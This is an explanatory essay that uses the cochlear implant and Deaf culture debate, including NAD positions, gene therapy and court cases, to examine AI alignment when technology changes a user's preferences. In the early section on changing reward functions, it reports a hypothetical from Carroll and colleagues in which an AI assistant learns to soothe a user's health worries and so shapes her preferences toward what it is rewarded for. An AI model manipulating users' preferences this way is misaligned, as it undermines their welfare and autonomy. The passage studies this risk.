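# Whose values count when technology changes the person: cochlear implants and AI alignment

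## What is the problem, and why compare it with cochlear implants?

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems act in ways that people want, value or would endorse. Researchers have usually taken a person's wants as given and asked how to build a system that serves them. That approach is harder to apply when the system, or a tool built on it, changes what the person wants. A similar difficulty has been part of the dispute over cochlear implants for decades. These surgically placed devices turn sound into electrical signals and send them to the auditory nerve. Parents who decide whether to give a deaf baby an implant help shape the adult who will later look back on that decision.

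An invented case shows how the problem could arise with AI. Helen is fifty and proud of her memory for people. She knows which friend has a sick father and which has quarrelled with her sister, and she thinks remembering such things is most of what friendship is. When she starts forgetting names, she buys a pair of glasses with an earpiece and an AI system. The aid tells her who is in front of her, reminds her what they last talked about and suggests something to ask. Two years later she sees more people than she ever did, has stopped trying to remember anything about them, and thinks her old pride was a kind of vanity. She is glad she bought the glasses. The Helen of two years before would have been dismayed, and would have said that these people are only acquaintances whose details are stored in a device. Nobody lied to her or pressured her to use the aid. If its job was to do what Helen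 wants, should it have followed her earlier wishes or her later ones?

Her glasses are an example of AI-mediated augmentation, a term for tools that use AI to extend a person's perception, memory, thought or communication. These tools can be implanted, worn or used on a screen.

### What an aligned system serves

Engineers cannot train a system on "what people want" until they have turned it into something a computer can score. In a simple version of one common method, learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers from a system. A second program learns from many such picks to predict which answer people would choose, and scores each answer. Developers then train the system to produce answers that score highly. The scoring rule is called a reward function, and it represents what people prefer.

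To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the most common one, Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Under this formula, the chance that someone picks option c rises exponentially with the utility U she expects from it, where U measures how much she wants the result. The number β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The formula allows for mistakes but not for changes in what she wants, because U does not vary with time.

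Leaving out the date means making the static-preference assumption, that the preferences an AI system serves do not change over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, found this assumption throughout the alignment techniques of the time and judged it convenient but unrealistic. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. The assistant has to disobey either her earlier request or her later one. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. It soothes her, she goes on eating badly, and she ends up content. She endorses the outcome by then, though it might have horrified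 her at the start. Helen's values also changed, but her case is milder because nobody trained her glasses to make her easier to please.

"What Helen wants" could also refer to her preferences, her values or her welfare. A preference ranks one option over another, as when she would rather wear the glasses to a party than leave them at home. A value is something she thinks worth caring about, such as attentiveness to friends, and it can be the reason for many preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of choices can leave out most of why somebody chose. Welfare is how well her life goes for her, and she can be wrong about that. For example, she might be lonelier than she was and not notice. Howard notes in *Transforming Others* (2015) that, according to the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, a person can reasonably prefer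 to have a trait that has shaped her character even if her life goes worse with it.

### How an implant works

Normally, vibrations of the eardrum pass into the cochlea, a structure in the inner ear, and move tiny hair cells. The hair cells turn this movement into electrical impulses, which the auditory nerve carries to the brain. Yale Medicine's *How Cochlear Implants Work* explains that in many deaf people, the hair cells have stopped working but the nerve still works. A hearing aid does little for them because it only makes sounds louder, and their ears can't convert those sounds into impulses.

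A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear. According to the National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD), a US government research institute, a microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a speech processor selects and arranges it. A transmitter passes the result to a receiver under the skin, which converts it into electric impulses. A string of electrodes then delivers the impulses to different regions of the auditory nerve. The signal that reaches the brain is coarser than in natural hearing, with up to 22 electrodes taking the place of some 20,000 hair cells (Campbell, MacSweeney and Woll, 2014, *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness*). NIDCD says the device gives a "useful representation of sounds" but does not restore normal hearing. By July 2022, surgeons had implanted more than a million of these devices.

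Every recipient has to learn to use the signal. An adult who once heard can match the new sensations to sounds she remembers, but a child born deaf has no such memories and must build hearing and spoken language from the signal itself. How well the child learns depends heavily on the age at which she starts.

### Why age matters

The sensitive period is the early years when a child's brain most readily acquires a first language or learns to use sound. For sound, much of the evidence comes from the timing of an early brain response, which arrives sooner as the hearing pathways mature. Campbell and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and others of 104 children born deaf, who had gone between 1.3 and 17.5 years without hearing. After six months with an implant, children who had been deaf for less than three and a half years had responses like those of hearing children. In children who had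 been deaf for seven years, the response never became normal, however long they used the device. *Association between cortical auditory evoked potentials recorded directly through cochlear implants* (2026) found a somewhat later decline, with timing that stayed stable in children who received implants by age six and a half and worsened sharply in those who received them after eight. The brain seems to lose its readiness gradually, rather than at a deadline of three and a half years.

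A normal brain response does not guarantee good language, but the language results also favour early implantation, and at an even younger age. *Receptive Vocabulary Outcomes in Children with Cochlear Implants* (2026) compared children by the age at which they first used the device. Among those with no additional difficulties, everyone who started before 12 months had a vocabulary in or above the expected range. Of those who started between 12 and 24 months, 8 per cent fell below it, compared with 52 per cent of those who started after 25 months. The groups were small (the 52 per cent represents twelve children), and whatever delayed a child's diagnosis may also have held back her language. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation*, nonetheless report a wide consensus for implanting before a child's first birthday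 when both ears have severe to profound loss. The US regulator has allowed implantation from nine months of age since 2020.

Early surgery does not guarantee that a child will benefit. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of child recipients have another condition, such as a malformed inner ear or a deficient auditory nerve, that makes the outcome especially hard to predict. Some of these children get little or no benefit from the device.

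Language, whether spoken or signed, also has a sensitive period. *Language acquisition for deaf children* warns that children who acquire no first language in the early years might never be completely fluent in any. Language deprivation is the lasting harm that comes from having no fully accessible language in early childhood, and *Education and health of children with hearing loss* places the critical years at roughly the first five. A baby who gets an implant and sees no signing depends on the device to acquire a first language in time. A baby can learn to sign without the device, but only if someone at home or nearby can sign. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the best guarantee of good language after an implant is a secure first language before it, however the child acquires it.

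### deaf and Deaf

Lowercase "deaf" describes a hearing condition, while capitalized "Deaf" describes membership of a signing community with its own culture. Someone who loses her hearing at seventy is deaf but probably not Deaf.

The spelling reflects a disagreement about what deafness is. On the medical model, deafness is an impairment in the person that doctors should treat where they can. On the social model, the disability comes from the person's surroundings. A common example is Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where deafness was once so common that hearing residents usually knew how to sign, and deaf islanders could talk to their neighbours. On the cultural model, Deaf people are a linguistic and cultural minority, and nothing in them needs repair. The social and cultural models can look alike, but their advocates disagree about schools. Advocates of the social model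 want deaf children in ordinary classrooms with proper support, while many who hold the cultural model value residential Deaf schools, where children learn the language and culture from one another.

A parent who holds the medical model sees the cochlear implant as a treatment with risks and benefits like any other. To someone who holds the cultural model, it can look like surgery on a healthy child to move her from one language group to another. Much of the opposition from Deaf organisations comes from this view.

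Most of the parents who make the decision are hearing. NIDCD's *Quick Statistics About Hearing, Balance, & Dizziness* reports that more than 90 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents, and Lillo-Martin (2021), in *Family ASL*, puts the figure for the United States at roughly 95 per cent. Both figures go back to one American study, Mitchell and Karchmer's *Chasing the mythical ten percent* (2004), which examined the often repeated claim that a tenth of deaf people have a deaf parent. Few of these parents know a sign language when the child is born, and many have never had reason to think about Deaf culture. Yet what they do in her first year or two partly determines whether she becomes part of a Deaf community they have never met.

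### What the two cases share

Philosophers call a change of this kind a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines this as an experience that teaches a person what it is like, which she could not have known without having it, and also changes her core preferences or goals. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, uses the case of a man deaf from birth who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering an implant. He cannot know what hearing will be like for him, so he cannot weigh it against the life he has. Paul also imagines a contented child-free person who, on all the evidence, would be far happier as a parent once parenthood had changed her preferences. If she simply maximises her satisfaction, she should give up her present self for the later one. Helen's position is similar, except that she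 drifted into it without any such forecast.

In both disputes, someone has to choose before the change, and the choice helps shape the person who will later judge it. Howard points out that children's interests and values are not yet fixed, so what parents decide now can affect what their children care about later. A child who gets an implant and grows up among hearing people may be glad to have it, but the same child might have been just as glad to grow up without one among signers.

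Waiting doesn't keep the question open either. If a deaf girl waits until she is sixteen to decide for herself about an implant, the sensitive period is long past, and sixteen years of deaf life have shaped what she wants. Helen would also have changed without her glasses, as her memory got worse and her friends might have bought glasses of their own.

The cases differ because Helen chose for herself and a baby cannot. But when people ask whose judgement should count, the candidates are much the same in both.

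- The earlier self, who has to live through the change and may have asked for protection against it, as Alice did. A baby has needs but no opinions about hearing or signing, so in her case there is hardly an earlier self to consult.
- The later self, who knows what the new life is like and has to go on living it. Her approval may be partly a product of the choice she approves of.
- A proxy, someone who decides on another's behalf. Parents have this role in law for a young child. Helen has no proxy in that sense, though whoever designs her aid makes many small decisions for her.
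- The community. Deaf adults know from the inside a life that most hearing parents can only guess at, and they have a stake in whether the next generation signs. Helen's friends did not buy the glasses, but they are on the other end of every conversation.
- An outside standard of welfare, which measures how well a life goes whatever the person living it happens to prefer. Somebody has to draw up the standard, and on deafness the philosophers disagree at the first step: Harman thinks it worse to be deaf than to hear, and Howard sees no sufficient reason to believe that a particular child's life would go better with an implant.

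## What did Deaf organisations object to, and does a community have a say?

Deaf organisations had no formal part in the decision to let American surgeons give deaf children cochlear implants. They protested afterwards, and one of their complaints was that nobody had consulted them. Within ten years the main national organisation had come to respect parents' right to choose an implant. In 2026 it took a harder line against a gene therapy that lets some deaf children hear without one.

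### Approval and protest, 1985 to 1991

In 1985 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed sales of the 22-channel Nucleus implant to adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak. Implants for adults were never the main issue in the dispute. The Canadian Association of the Deaf, for example, raises questions about implants for young deaf children, who still have to learn a first language. It accepts that the device may help some deaf adults and leaves the decision to them.

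Trials of the implant in adolescents began in 1985, and trials in children under ten followed in late 1986. On 27 June 1990 the FDA approved the implant for ages 2 to 17, relying on a report from the manufacturer about 200 children. Seven months later the board of the National Association of the Deaf (NAD), an advocacy organisation founded by deaf Americans in 1880, adopted *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), which called the approval "unsound scientifically, procedurally, and ethically". A task force of six had written the paper under Harlan Lane, a psychologist known for his books on Deaf history and culture.

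The task force saw no evidence that the implant materially benefited children deaf from an early age or would help them learn English. It thought many of them would hear speech better with ordinary hearing aids. It also listed possible effects that nobody had studied, such as whether years of speech training might delay a child's learning to sign or leave her an outsider among Deaf people as an adult.

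The verdict of no benefit has not held up, as the vocabulary results for early implantation show. But the first children to get implants were usually over five and completely deaf, as Karen Kirk, the speaker on outcomes, recalled in CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001), the transcript of a teleconference run by the US public health agency. Most could make out the rhythm of speech and some vowels but understood very little by listening alone. The NAD was judging that device in those children, so its doubts were reasonable at the time.

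The procedural complaint was that the FDA had formally consulted ear surgeons, hearing scientists, manufacturers and parents but no organisation of deaf people. The task force expected many implanted children to eventually sign and join the Deaf community, so it thought the people who knew that life best should have been consulted. This complaint does not depend on how well the device works, and the NAD has repeated it ever since.

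The first ethical objection was to the surgery, which was invasive, experimental and not lifesaving. The task force added that hearing parents often knew little about Deaf life, and that deaf adults overwhelmingly declined implants when offered them. Their refusal is good evidence of what suits them now, but weak evidence of what they would have thought had they grown up with an implant. They had already built lives around signing, and would probably have got much less from the device than a small child would, because their sensitive period for sound was over.

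Lane's task force went furthest in its closing objection. It wrote that Deaf people are a linguistic and cultural minority, and that society should not change a child biologically to make her part of the majority, even if the change would spare her some of the burdens of minority life. Better results would not resolve this objection, and a flawless implant would make it more pressing because more parents would want one.

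The NAD asked the FDA to withdraw its approval and asked hospitals to refuse to implant children who had been deaf from an early age. If parents requested the surgery anyway, the implant team was to hand them a copy of the position paper.

### A softer line on implants

The next official review addressed the evidence but not most of the other objections. In May 1995 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, convened a panel of 14 to hear from 24 experts. More than 12,000 people worldwide had implants by then. According to NIH's *Cochlear Implants in Adults and Children* (1995), implanted children perceived speech better with each year of use, and a year after surgery their own speech was about twice as intelligible as that of profoundly deaf children generally. The panel accepted children aged two and over as candidates.

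The government's panel could say less about the NAD's other questions. The reports on language covered small numbers of children, nobody yet had data on how they did at school, and the psychological effects needed more study. The NAD had asked four years earlier what implants would do to a child's signing. The panel did not directly address how children acquire sign language, because the conference was about implant technology. It discussed signing mainly for its effect on speech, and found that children in speech training spoke more clearly than children in programmes that included signing.

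The NAD changed its position in 2000. Its new statement, which the CDC transcript reproduces in full, recognised parents' right to make informed choices and respected a choice to implant. The NAD no longer asked the FDA to withdraw anything or surgeons to refuse anyone. The statement also left out the earlier argument against moving children from a minority to the majority.

Part of the explanation is that implants had improved and spread, and the NAD acknowledged that they had become "part of today's reality". It had also stopped treating an implant and a Deaf life as alternatives, observing that many people with implants sign and take an active part in the Deaf community. It called the device a tool, not a cure, because a child with an implant is still deaf. On that view, parents who choose surgery don't take their child away from the community, as long as she also learns to sign.

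The NAD still kept much of its criticism. It wanted parents to meet deaf adults, with and without implants, before deciding. It wrote that doctors might understand the inner ear but were "not experts regarding the inner lives of deaf children and adults". It asked for research independent of the manufacturers and for implanted children to keep signing. It also warned that surgery can destroy whatever hearing a child has left, which would rule out going back to a hearing aid later. The NAD said parents still had reasonable grounds to decline an implant.

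Deaf opinion was more varied than that of the NAD's board, and some activists never accepted the softer position. In June 2009 the campaign group Audism Free America ("audism" means prejudice in favour of hearing and speaking) petitioned the FDA for an independent investigation into the effects of implants on children. It cited scholars who saw the spread of implants, combined with schooling that excluded sign language, as a form of eugenics that could end in cultural genocide.

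### Gene therapy reopens the dispute

Gene therapy is meant to restore the part of the ear that an implant bypasses. Children with two faulty copies of a gene called OTOF cannot make enough working otoferlin, a protein that the inner hair cells need to pass signals to the auditory nerve. The rest of the ear may work normally. To supply the protein, a surgeon infuses the cochlea with harmless viruses that carry a working copy of the gene into the hair cells. The gene is too long for one virus, so two viruses each carry part of it, and the parts join inside the cell.

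Gallaudet University's *Bioethicist Teresa Blankmeyer Burke sought out for her views on gene therapy* describes early gene therapy trials in Shanghai and Philadelphia that restored partial hearing to a total of seven children. On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved the first such treatment, Regeneron's Otarmeni. The approval came 61 days after the application was filed, according to the US health department's press office.

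The trial behind it was small. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Liang, 2026), written for the FDA's review committee, reports that investigators treated 24 children, all with profound hearing loss, and had 24-week results for 20 of them.

- Sixteen of the 20 (80 per cent) could hear tones at 70 decibels or quieter, on average. Before treatment they had needed more than 90, which is the range of profound deafness.
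- Fourteen of the 20 (70 per cent) showed a response to clicks in the hearing pathway of the brainstem, at or below the level that the investigators had set.

*Lunsotogene Parvec Becomes First FDA-Approved Gene Therapy for OTOF-Related Hearing Loss* (McNulty, 2026) reports that, with longer follow-up, 42 per cent of the participants who could be assessed reached normal hearing and could hear whispers. The trial had no untreated group, but the FDA compared the children with records of more than 200 people with the same condition. None of those people had improved on their own, so chance recovery is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain whether the hearing lasts and how it affects speech and quality of life, and the FDA made the approval conditional on a longer study of these questions. Regeneron's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) gives the children's ages as 10 months to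 16 years and lists ear infections, vomiting and nausea as the most common side effects.

The investigators did not treat any ear that already had a cochlear implant, and the approval covers only ears that have never had one. Parents of a baby with this form of deafness therefore face a choice that did not exist a year earlier. Under the present approval, implants in both ears rule out Otarmeni, but a child with one implant can still be treated in the other ear. Families who chose early surgery in 2024 followed the best advice of the day, but they ruled out, in the implanted ears, a treatment they could not have counted on. The NAD's 2000 warning that an implant can rule out a later choice now applies to Otarmeni as well as to hearing aids.

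The health department celebrated, and its press office collected dozens of reactions from doctors, families, journalists and the company. In one, a mother was glad that her son could now hear her tell him how much she loves him. Only one reaction, from the director of the family organisation Hands & Voices, mentioned sign language, and none came from the NAD.

The National Association of the Deaf gave its own answer two weeks later, on 7 May, in *Standing Our Ground* (2026). The association accepts gene therapy for serious and life-threatening conditions but "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status or eliminate Deaf identity". It compares targeting deafness for elimination to historical eugenics, and it wants the money spent on access, education and jobs instead. It also asks researchers to involve Deaf leaders at every stage and warns that families often choose on the basis of medical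 information alone, without ever having met a Deaf community.

In 2000 the NAD criticised how parents came to decide about implants but respected their decisions. In 2026, by contrast, it opposed the use of the treatment itself. Unlike in 1991, it did not ask the FDA to withdraw approval, nor did it ask doctors to turn families away. It still called informed choice essential, which leaves its position somewhat unsettled, because a parent who has met Deaf adults, learned some sign and read everything the NAD recommends may still want her child to hear.

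The NAD did not explain why it treats implants and gene therapy differently, but its account of implants suggests a reason. A child with an implant is still deaf. She hears little or nothing when the device is off, she has good reason to sign, and she may well come to know other deaf people. A child whose gene therapy succeeds completely is a hearing child. The NAD's tolerance of implants in 2000 rested on their not being a cure. Otarmeni comes close to a cure for some children, so the 1991 argument about moving children into the majority could be made again.

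Gallaudet University in Washington, which Congress chartered in 1864 to serve deaf students, took a more permissive view. The day after the approval, its Gene Editing Think Tank, a group of staff with expertise in genetics, philosophy and history, issued a statement through the university. "We knew this moment was coming," they wrote. "That does not make it easier." The group expected some deaf people to welcome the treatment and others to grieve, and called both responses legitimate.

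Gallaudet University (2026) announced its full institutional position on 10 November. In *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future*, the university accepts that these technologies may bring important medical benefits and respects every family's right to an informed choice. It also holds that Deaf people are an essential part of human diversity and must shape and lead the decisions about their future. It has committed to research, public discussion and Deaf leadership, and plans a national survey of opinion.

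The two halves of that position are consistent if they apply to different decisions. A family decides about its own child, while researchers, regulators and insurers decide which treatments exist, who pays for them and what a clinic tells parents on the day of the diagnosis. Deaf people can lead or share in these wider decisions without overruling any family. Gallaudet gives historical reasons for wanting them to have that role. In 1880 a congress of educators in Milan voted to remove sign languages from deaf schools, and in the early twentieth century about 30 US states passed sterilisation laws. Supporters said both measures were for deaf people's good. The university wants governments to consider this history when they regulate the new tools, though it does not equate today's researchers with those reformers.

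It also separates gene therapy from gene editing, a distinction the NAD tends to blur when it talks of a society that would "edit out" variation. Otarmeni adds a gene without changing the child's own DNA, and the child cannot pass that gene on. Editing an embryo would also change the resulting child's descendants, and US clinics are not allowed to do it.

Otarmeni alone does not threaten any community. The form of deafness it treats affects about 50 newborns a year in the United States, and Gallaudet University's *Faculty experts in biology philosophy and history consider what gene editing means* points out that many people's deafness has no genetic cause at all. The worry is about later treatments. In August 2026 doctors treated the first child in a trial for deafness caused by mutations in GJB2, the most common genetic cause in North America and Europe. If that treatment works as well as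 Otarmeni, far fewer deaf children will grow up deaf.

### Does a child owe anything to a culture?

Impact Ethics' *Gene Therapy* explains the fear. If doctors can treat inherited deafness, fewer children will be deaf, and the number of signers will eventually fall below what a flourishing community needs. The community will then die out. This forecast is plausible, though nobody knows how fast it would happen, and it doesn't settle whether anyone has a reason to withhold a treatment from a particular child.

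Harlan Lane thought the Deaf community did have a say. In *Ethical Issues in Cochlear Implant Surgery* (1997), he and the physician Michael Grodin asked whether implanting children would be ethical even if the device gave most of them nearly normal hearing. This is the right test because it sets aside whether implants work. Lane regarded what he called the Deaf-World as much like an ethnic group, with its own language, customs, arts and history. On this view, a child born deaf has a place in it because of how her body works, whoever her parents are. He and Grodin compared her hearing parents with a couple who adopt a child of another race and need to take seriously a heritage they do not share with her. If majorities should not use surgery to shrink an ethnic minority, they should not use it to shrink the Deaf-World, even with kind intentions.

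The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked what follows if Deaf culture really is a culture. In *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005), he argued that the answer depends on what a culture does for its members. If it gives them a range of lives to choose from, a child needs a rich culture, but not a particular one, and the hearing majority can supply it. If a culture instead makes people who they are, its loss is much harder to compensate for, and Deaf parents have a stronger claim to pass theirs on. Sparrow's *Implants and Ethnocide* (2010) considers ethnocide, the destruction of a culture without the killing of its members. This can happen when a majority absorbs a minority's children, even if each child does well in life.

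The bioethicist Dena Davis answered Lane and Grodin in *Cochlear Implants and the Claims of Culture?* (1997). She denied that a physical trait can make anyone a member of a culture. People enter a culture by growing up in it or by joining it, and a deaf baby in a hearing family has done neither. Even if Deafness is a culture, parents who choose an implant for her do not take away a culture she already had. Davis also argued that parents should not close off a child's future to serve a group's purposes.

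Another philosopher, Neil Levy, reached a similar conclusion in *Reconsidering Cochlear Implants* (2002). He separated three claims: that deafness is not a disability, that treating it as one insults deaf people, and that implants threaten Deaf culture. He took the third claim seriously, but argued that if hearing would serve a child better, it is wrong to make her bear the burden of preserving a culture.

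Much of the disagreement stems from the unusual way Deaf people pass on their language. Most minorities pass theirs from parent to child, but few deaf children have deaf parents, so Deaf people pass on their language largely at schools and clubs, to other people's children. This makes the community more fragile than most, because it depends on the decisions of parents who do not belong to it. It also weakens the community's claim to those children. A Welsh-speaking couple who raise their son in Welsh are passing on their own language, but no Welsh speaker thinks he has a similar right over his English neighbours' children.

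Davis and Levy seem right that no child has a duty to stay deaf for the sake of a culture. But she has no duty to become hearing for the majority's sake either, so their argument cannot show that an implant is good for her. It also does not settle what a government should fund. A state that may not forbid implants can still decide how much to spend on curing deafness and how much on teaching families to sign, and a minority can fairly object if all the money goes to the cure. Deaf culture needs people who sign, but they do not all have to be deaf. A deaf child with an implant can still join the Deaf community, and so can a hearing child whose parents sign.

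### How 31 families can decide for 29 others

The problem of cultural survival has a smaller version that can arise in one town within a few years. People can take this smaller problem seriously without believing that cultures have rights.

A hypothetical district has 60 families, each with one young deaf child. It has one school where teachers and pupils sign, and the education authority closes any school with fewer than 30 pupils. Thirty-one families choose implants and send their children to ordinary schools. The other 29 want their children to sign and to grow up among other signers, but the signing school closes because it has only 29 pupils.

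The 29 families still have the right to decline an implant, and nobody overruled them or pressed them to accept one. But they wanted to use that right to send their children to that school, and now they can't. They can move house, teach their children at home or send them to an ordinary school with an interpreter, where each child may be the only signer in the class.

It is hard to blame the 31 families who chose implants. The signing school would have stayed open if any one of them had chosen it, but each family was deciding for its own child and could not have known that the school's survival depended on its choice. If 40 families had chosen implants, no single family could have kept the school open by choosing differently. Large harms can happen this way even when nobody makes a choice that looks wrong.

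Counting how many families choose implants can also misrepresent what they prefer. Suppose six of the 31 families liked the signing school but chose implants because they had heard it was going to close. If they had expected it to stay open, it would have had 35 pupils and stayed open. A rumour could therefore determine whether the same 60 families, with the same wishes, kept the school. Suppose that after the closure, 12 of the remaining 29 families give up and choose implants, later than is ideal for their children. Now 43 of the 60 families have chosen implants. An official who counts them will conclude that nearly three-quarters of families prefer implants, although only 25 would have chosen one with a thriving signing school nearby.

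It does not follow that the 29 families may stop the other 31 from choosing implants. The 31 children would then go without implants to keep a school open, which is the arrangement that Davis and Levy object to. But the authority chose the minimum of 30 pupils, and it could fund the school with 29, or 20. Children with implants could attend too. If one of the 31 families had wanted both an implant and a signing school for its child, there would have been 30 pupils. The NAD asked for something close to this in 2000, when it wanted implanted children to be taught in both sign and English. The families' choices conflict because the authority has tied the choice of a device to the choice of a school, and it can separate the two without taking a decision away from anyone.

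### Three losses that need separate answers

People who say that implants or gene therapy threaten the Deaf community can mean that something valuable will vanish from the world, that living Deaf people will suffer, or that families who decline the technology will lose an option. People often make these claims together, but the harms have different victims and need different remedies.

Deaf culture has value in itself. Sign languages are full languages with their own grammar, poetry and humour, and the world would be poorer without them even if nobody was left to miss them. Gallaudet's idea of Deaf Gain, which covers what signing and deaf ways of living contribute to everyone, is partly a claim about this value. It is a good reason to teach sign languages, record them and pay for theatre in them, but a poor reason to withhold a treatment from a child, just as the beauty of a dying language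 is no reason to forbid parents to bring up their children in another one.

Harm to living members is a stronger reason for other people to act, because somebody suffers it. A Deaf woman of forty may have built her marriage, friendships and work around signing. If few children sign after her, she may grow old with fewer people to talk to and fewer services in her language. She may also take the enthusiasm for curing deafness as a negative judgement of her life. Other people's children do not owe her their company, but she can reasonably ask for interpreters, public services in sign, and a say when officials decide how doctors describe her life to new parents. The NAD and Gallaudet ask for this kind of say, which does not require a veto over treatment.

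The families in the example have lost an option, whether or not Deaf culture is valuable in itself. They may be hearing people who belong to no Deaf community and judged that a signing school would suit their child. Anyone who relies on a shared service could have the same complaint if the service needs a certain number of users and too many people stop using it.

So the loss of options is the claim that applies most directly to people who decline AI augmentation. Suppose Helen's friend Ruth doesn't want the glasses. When most of their circle wear them, people stop introducing themselves at parties, because everyone else's glasses identify them. Once most patients arrive with an assistant that remembers for them, the local clinic lets go of the receptionist who used to explain things twice. Ruth is as free as ever to do without the glasses, but it's no longer easy. A designer who looks only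 at whether each user is happy with her own pair will miss this, since Ruth isn't a user.

The claim about living members applies only partly to people who decline AI aids. Ruth may miss the company of people who remember things the way she does, and if her memory is failing she may resent the assumption that she needs fixing. But she has no history like the one that began in Milan, in which schools punished children for using the language they had. The claim about a culture's own value applies least, because these people have no common language and, for now, no schools or history of their own. Someone could still argue that remembering friends unaided is a practice worth keeping alive, as Helen once believed, but that would defend the practice without showing that a community was at risk.

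Ruth is also better placed than the 29 families in one respect. She can change her mind at sixty and learn to use the glasses in a week or two, whereas a deaf child whose school closes may lose years when she most needed other signers. Just as the education authority can keep the school open, the clinic can keep the receptionist after too few people use her to justify the job.

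## Who may decide for a child whose values the decision will shape?

If a Deaf community has no veto over a child's treatment, the decision stays with the child's family unless a court takes it away. Courts in Michigan and in Goslar, Germany, considered doing so after deaf parents refused implants for their deaf children. The parents won both cases, but for different reasons.

### Michigan, 2002

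Lee Larson, a deaf mother in Michigan, went out of town in 2001 and left her two deaf sons with a friend, who abused them. A family court found that she had neglected the boys by leaving them there, made them temporary wards, and placed them in foster care while she took parenting classes. According to the fullest account of what followed, law professor Alicia Ouellette's *Hearing the Deaf* (2011), the family used American Sign Language, but the foster parents only spoke to the boys and their school taught only through speech.

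In April 2002 Joseph Tevlin, the boys' court-appointed lawyer, asked the judge to order implants for the boys, who were 3 and 4. Tevlin argued that they needed the devices to reach their full potential and that the "window of opportunity" closed after age 4. The county prosecutor joined him and called Larson's refusal medical neglect. The boys' father also opposed the surgery, and no state agency supported it, according to Hall's *Boston Globe* report, *Michigan Judge Rules Deaf Boys Needn't Undergo Surgery* (2002).

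Much of the testimony was about whether implants work. The state's expert said that without them the boys' brains would not develop properly. The Michigan Deaf Association replied that a child's brain needs a language, though not necessarily a spoken one, according to *The Cochlear Implant Trial* (Montgomery, 2002), a report for a disability magazine. The association was right about that, but by then the boys were living and going to school among people who did not sign. Harlan Lane, the psychologist who had led the National Association of the Deaf's 1991 task force, testified that children born deaf do poorly with implants. He was too pessimistic about that, but he also warned that an implant could rule out a later treatment to restore natural hearing. Otarmeni, such a treatment, was approved in 2026, and the approval does exclude implanted ears.

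Michigan Protection and Advocacy Service, a disability rights organisation, argued in its *Amicus Curiae Memorandum of Law Asserting No Jurisdiction* that the court did not need to settle any of this. It cited Michigan Legislature's *MCL 722.124a*, a state law on children in foster care under which only a parent or guardian can consent to non-emergency elective surgery. A court gains that power once it has permanently ended the parents' rights, and Larson still had hers. She was in court because she had left her sons with the wrong person, and nobody disputed that she was competent to decide about implants.

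Judge Kathleen Feeney ruled on 4 October, after five days of testimony. She had "no doubt it would be in their best interest to have implants", according to a local newspaper report, *Deaf mom gets the 'no' she wants* (Mcclellan, 2002). She still refused to order them, because the law left the choice to the parent except in an emergency, and this was not one. She also noted that Larson would not take part in the after-care, and worried that Larson might shun the boys if they had implants, which Larson said she would never do.

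Feeney agreed with Tevlin that the surgery would benefit the two boys, but she also agreed with Larson about who had the authority to decide, and she ruled on that basis. Hall reports that if Larson permanently lost custody, Feeney would decide whether to order the surgery. She could then have ordered it without changing her view of what was good for the boys. The rule has not changed since, and Michigan Courts' *Child's Medical Treatment*, part of a handbook for judges, still gives it in the same terms.

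Montgomery complained that the judge was considering whether implants were good for the boys instead of who had the right to choose. A Deaf activist asked, more sharply, whether anyone would have pressed for surgery if hearing parents had refused it.

### Goslar, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 the chief ear, nose and throat doctor at the city hospital in Braunschweig offered an implant to a deaf boy not yet two. His parents, both deaf, declined. According to the German magazine fluter, the hospital called in a lawyer, who alerted the youth welfare office, which referred the family to the court in nearby Goslar. The boy's mother said the family lived in Deaf culture and used only sign language at home. She and her husband were also unwilling to put him through a general anaesthetic, drilling into his skull and years of training for a result nobody could guarantee.

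According to a second-hand account on a deaf news site, *German doctor takes parents to court* (Howlett, 2017), the doctor thought that parents alone should not have the final say over a treatment that affects the patient's way of life so much. The worry is reasonable because parents can get such a decision badly wrong, but a hospital can also get it wrong and does not have to raise the child afterwards.

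German courts can restrict parents' rights only if a child's welfare is in danger and the parents will not or cannot protect it. According to fluter, before this case judges had ordered treatment against parents' wishes only to save a life. On 29 January 2019 the Goslar court ordered no measures. It found that the boy's welfare was not in danger and that a "compulsion to hear" was incompatible with the UN convention on the rights of disabled people. This summary comes from a press release, *Die Dokumentation zur Fachtagung „Cochlea Implantat* (2020), by the Deutscher Gehörlosen-Bund, Germany's national Deaf association and an interested party. *Das Geschenk* (Barišić, 2019), an Austrian magazine article, adds two reasons from the court's order, that the boy did not need an implant to survive and that deaf people also lead happy lives of high quality.

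The argument from the UN convention is the weakest part. Two months before the ruling, the Deaf association held a conference on forced implantation. Its proceedings, Deutscher Gehörlosen-Bund's *Cochlea Implantat (CI)*, show that even allies of the parents were unsure what the convention requires. Ulrich Hase, who chaired an umbrella group of German associations for people with hearing loss, opposed all compulsion but said the convention does not settle how far parents may decide for their children. The federal disability commissioner, Jürgen Dusel, found articles in it relevant to both sides, including a right to the best attainable health care and a right to live independently.

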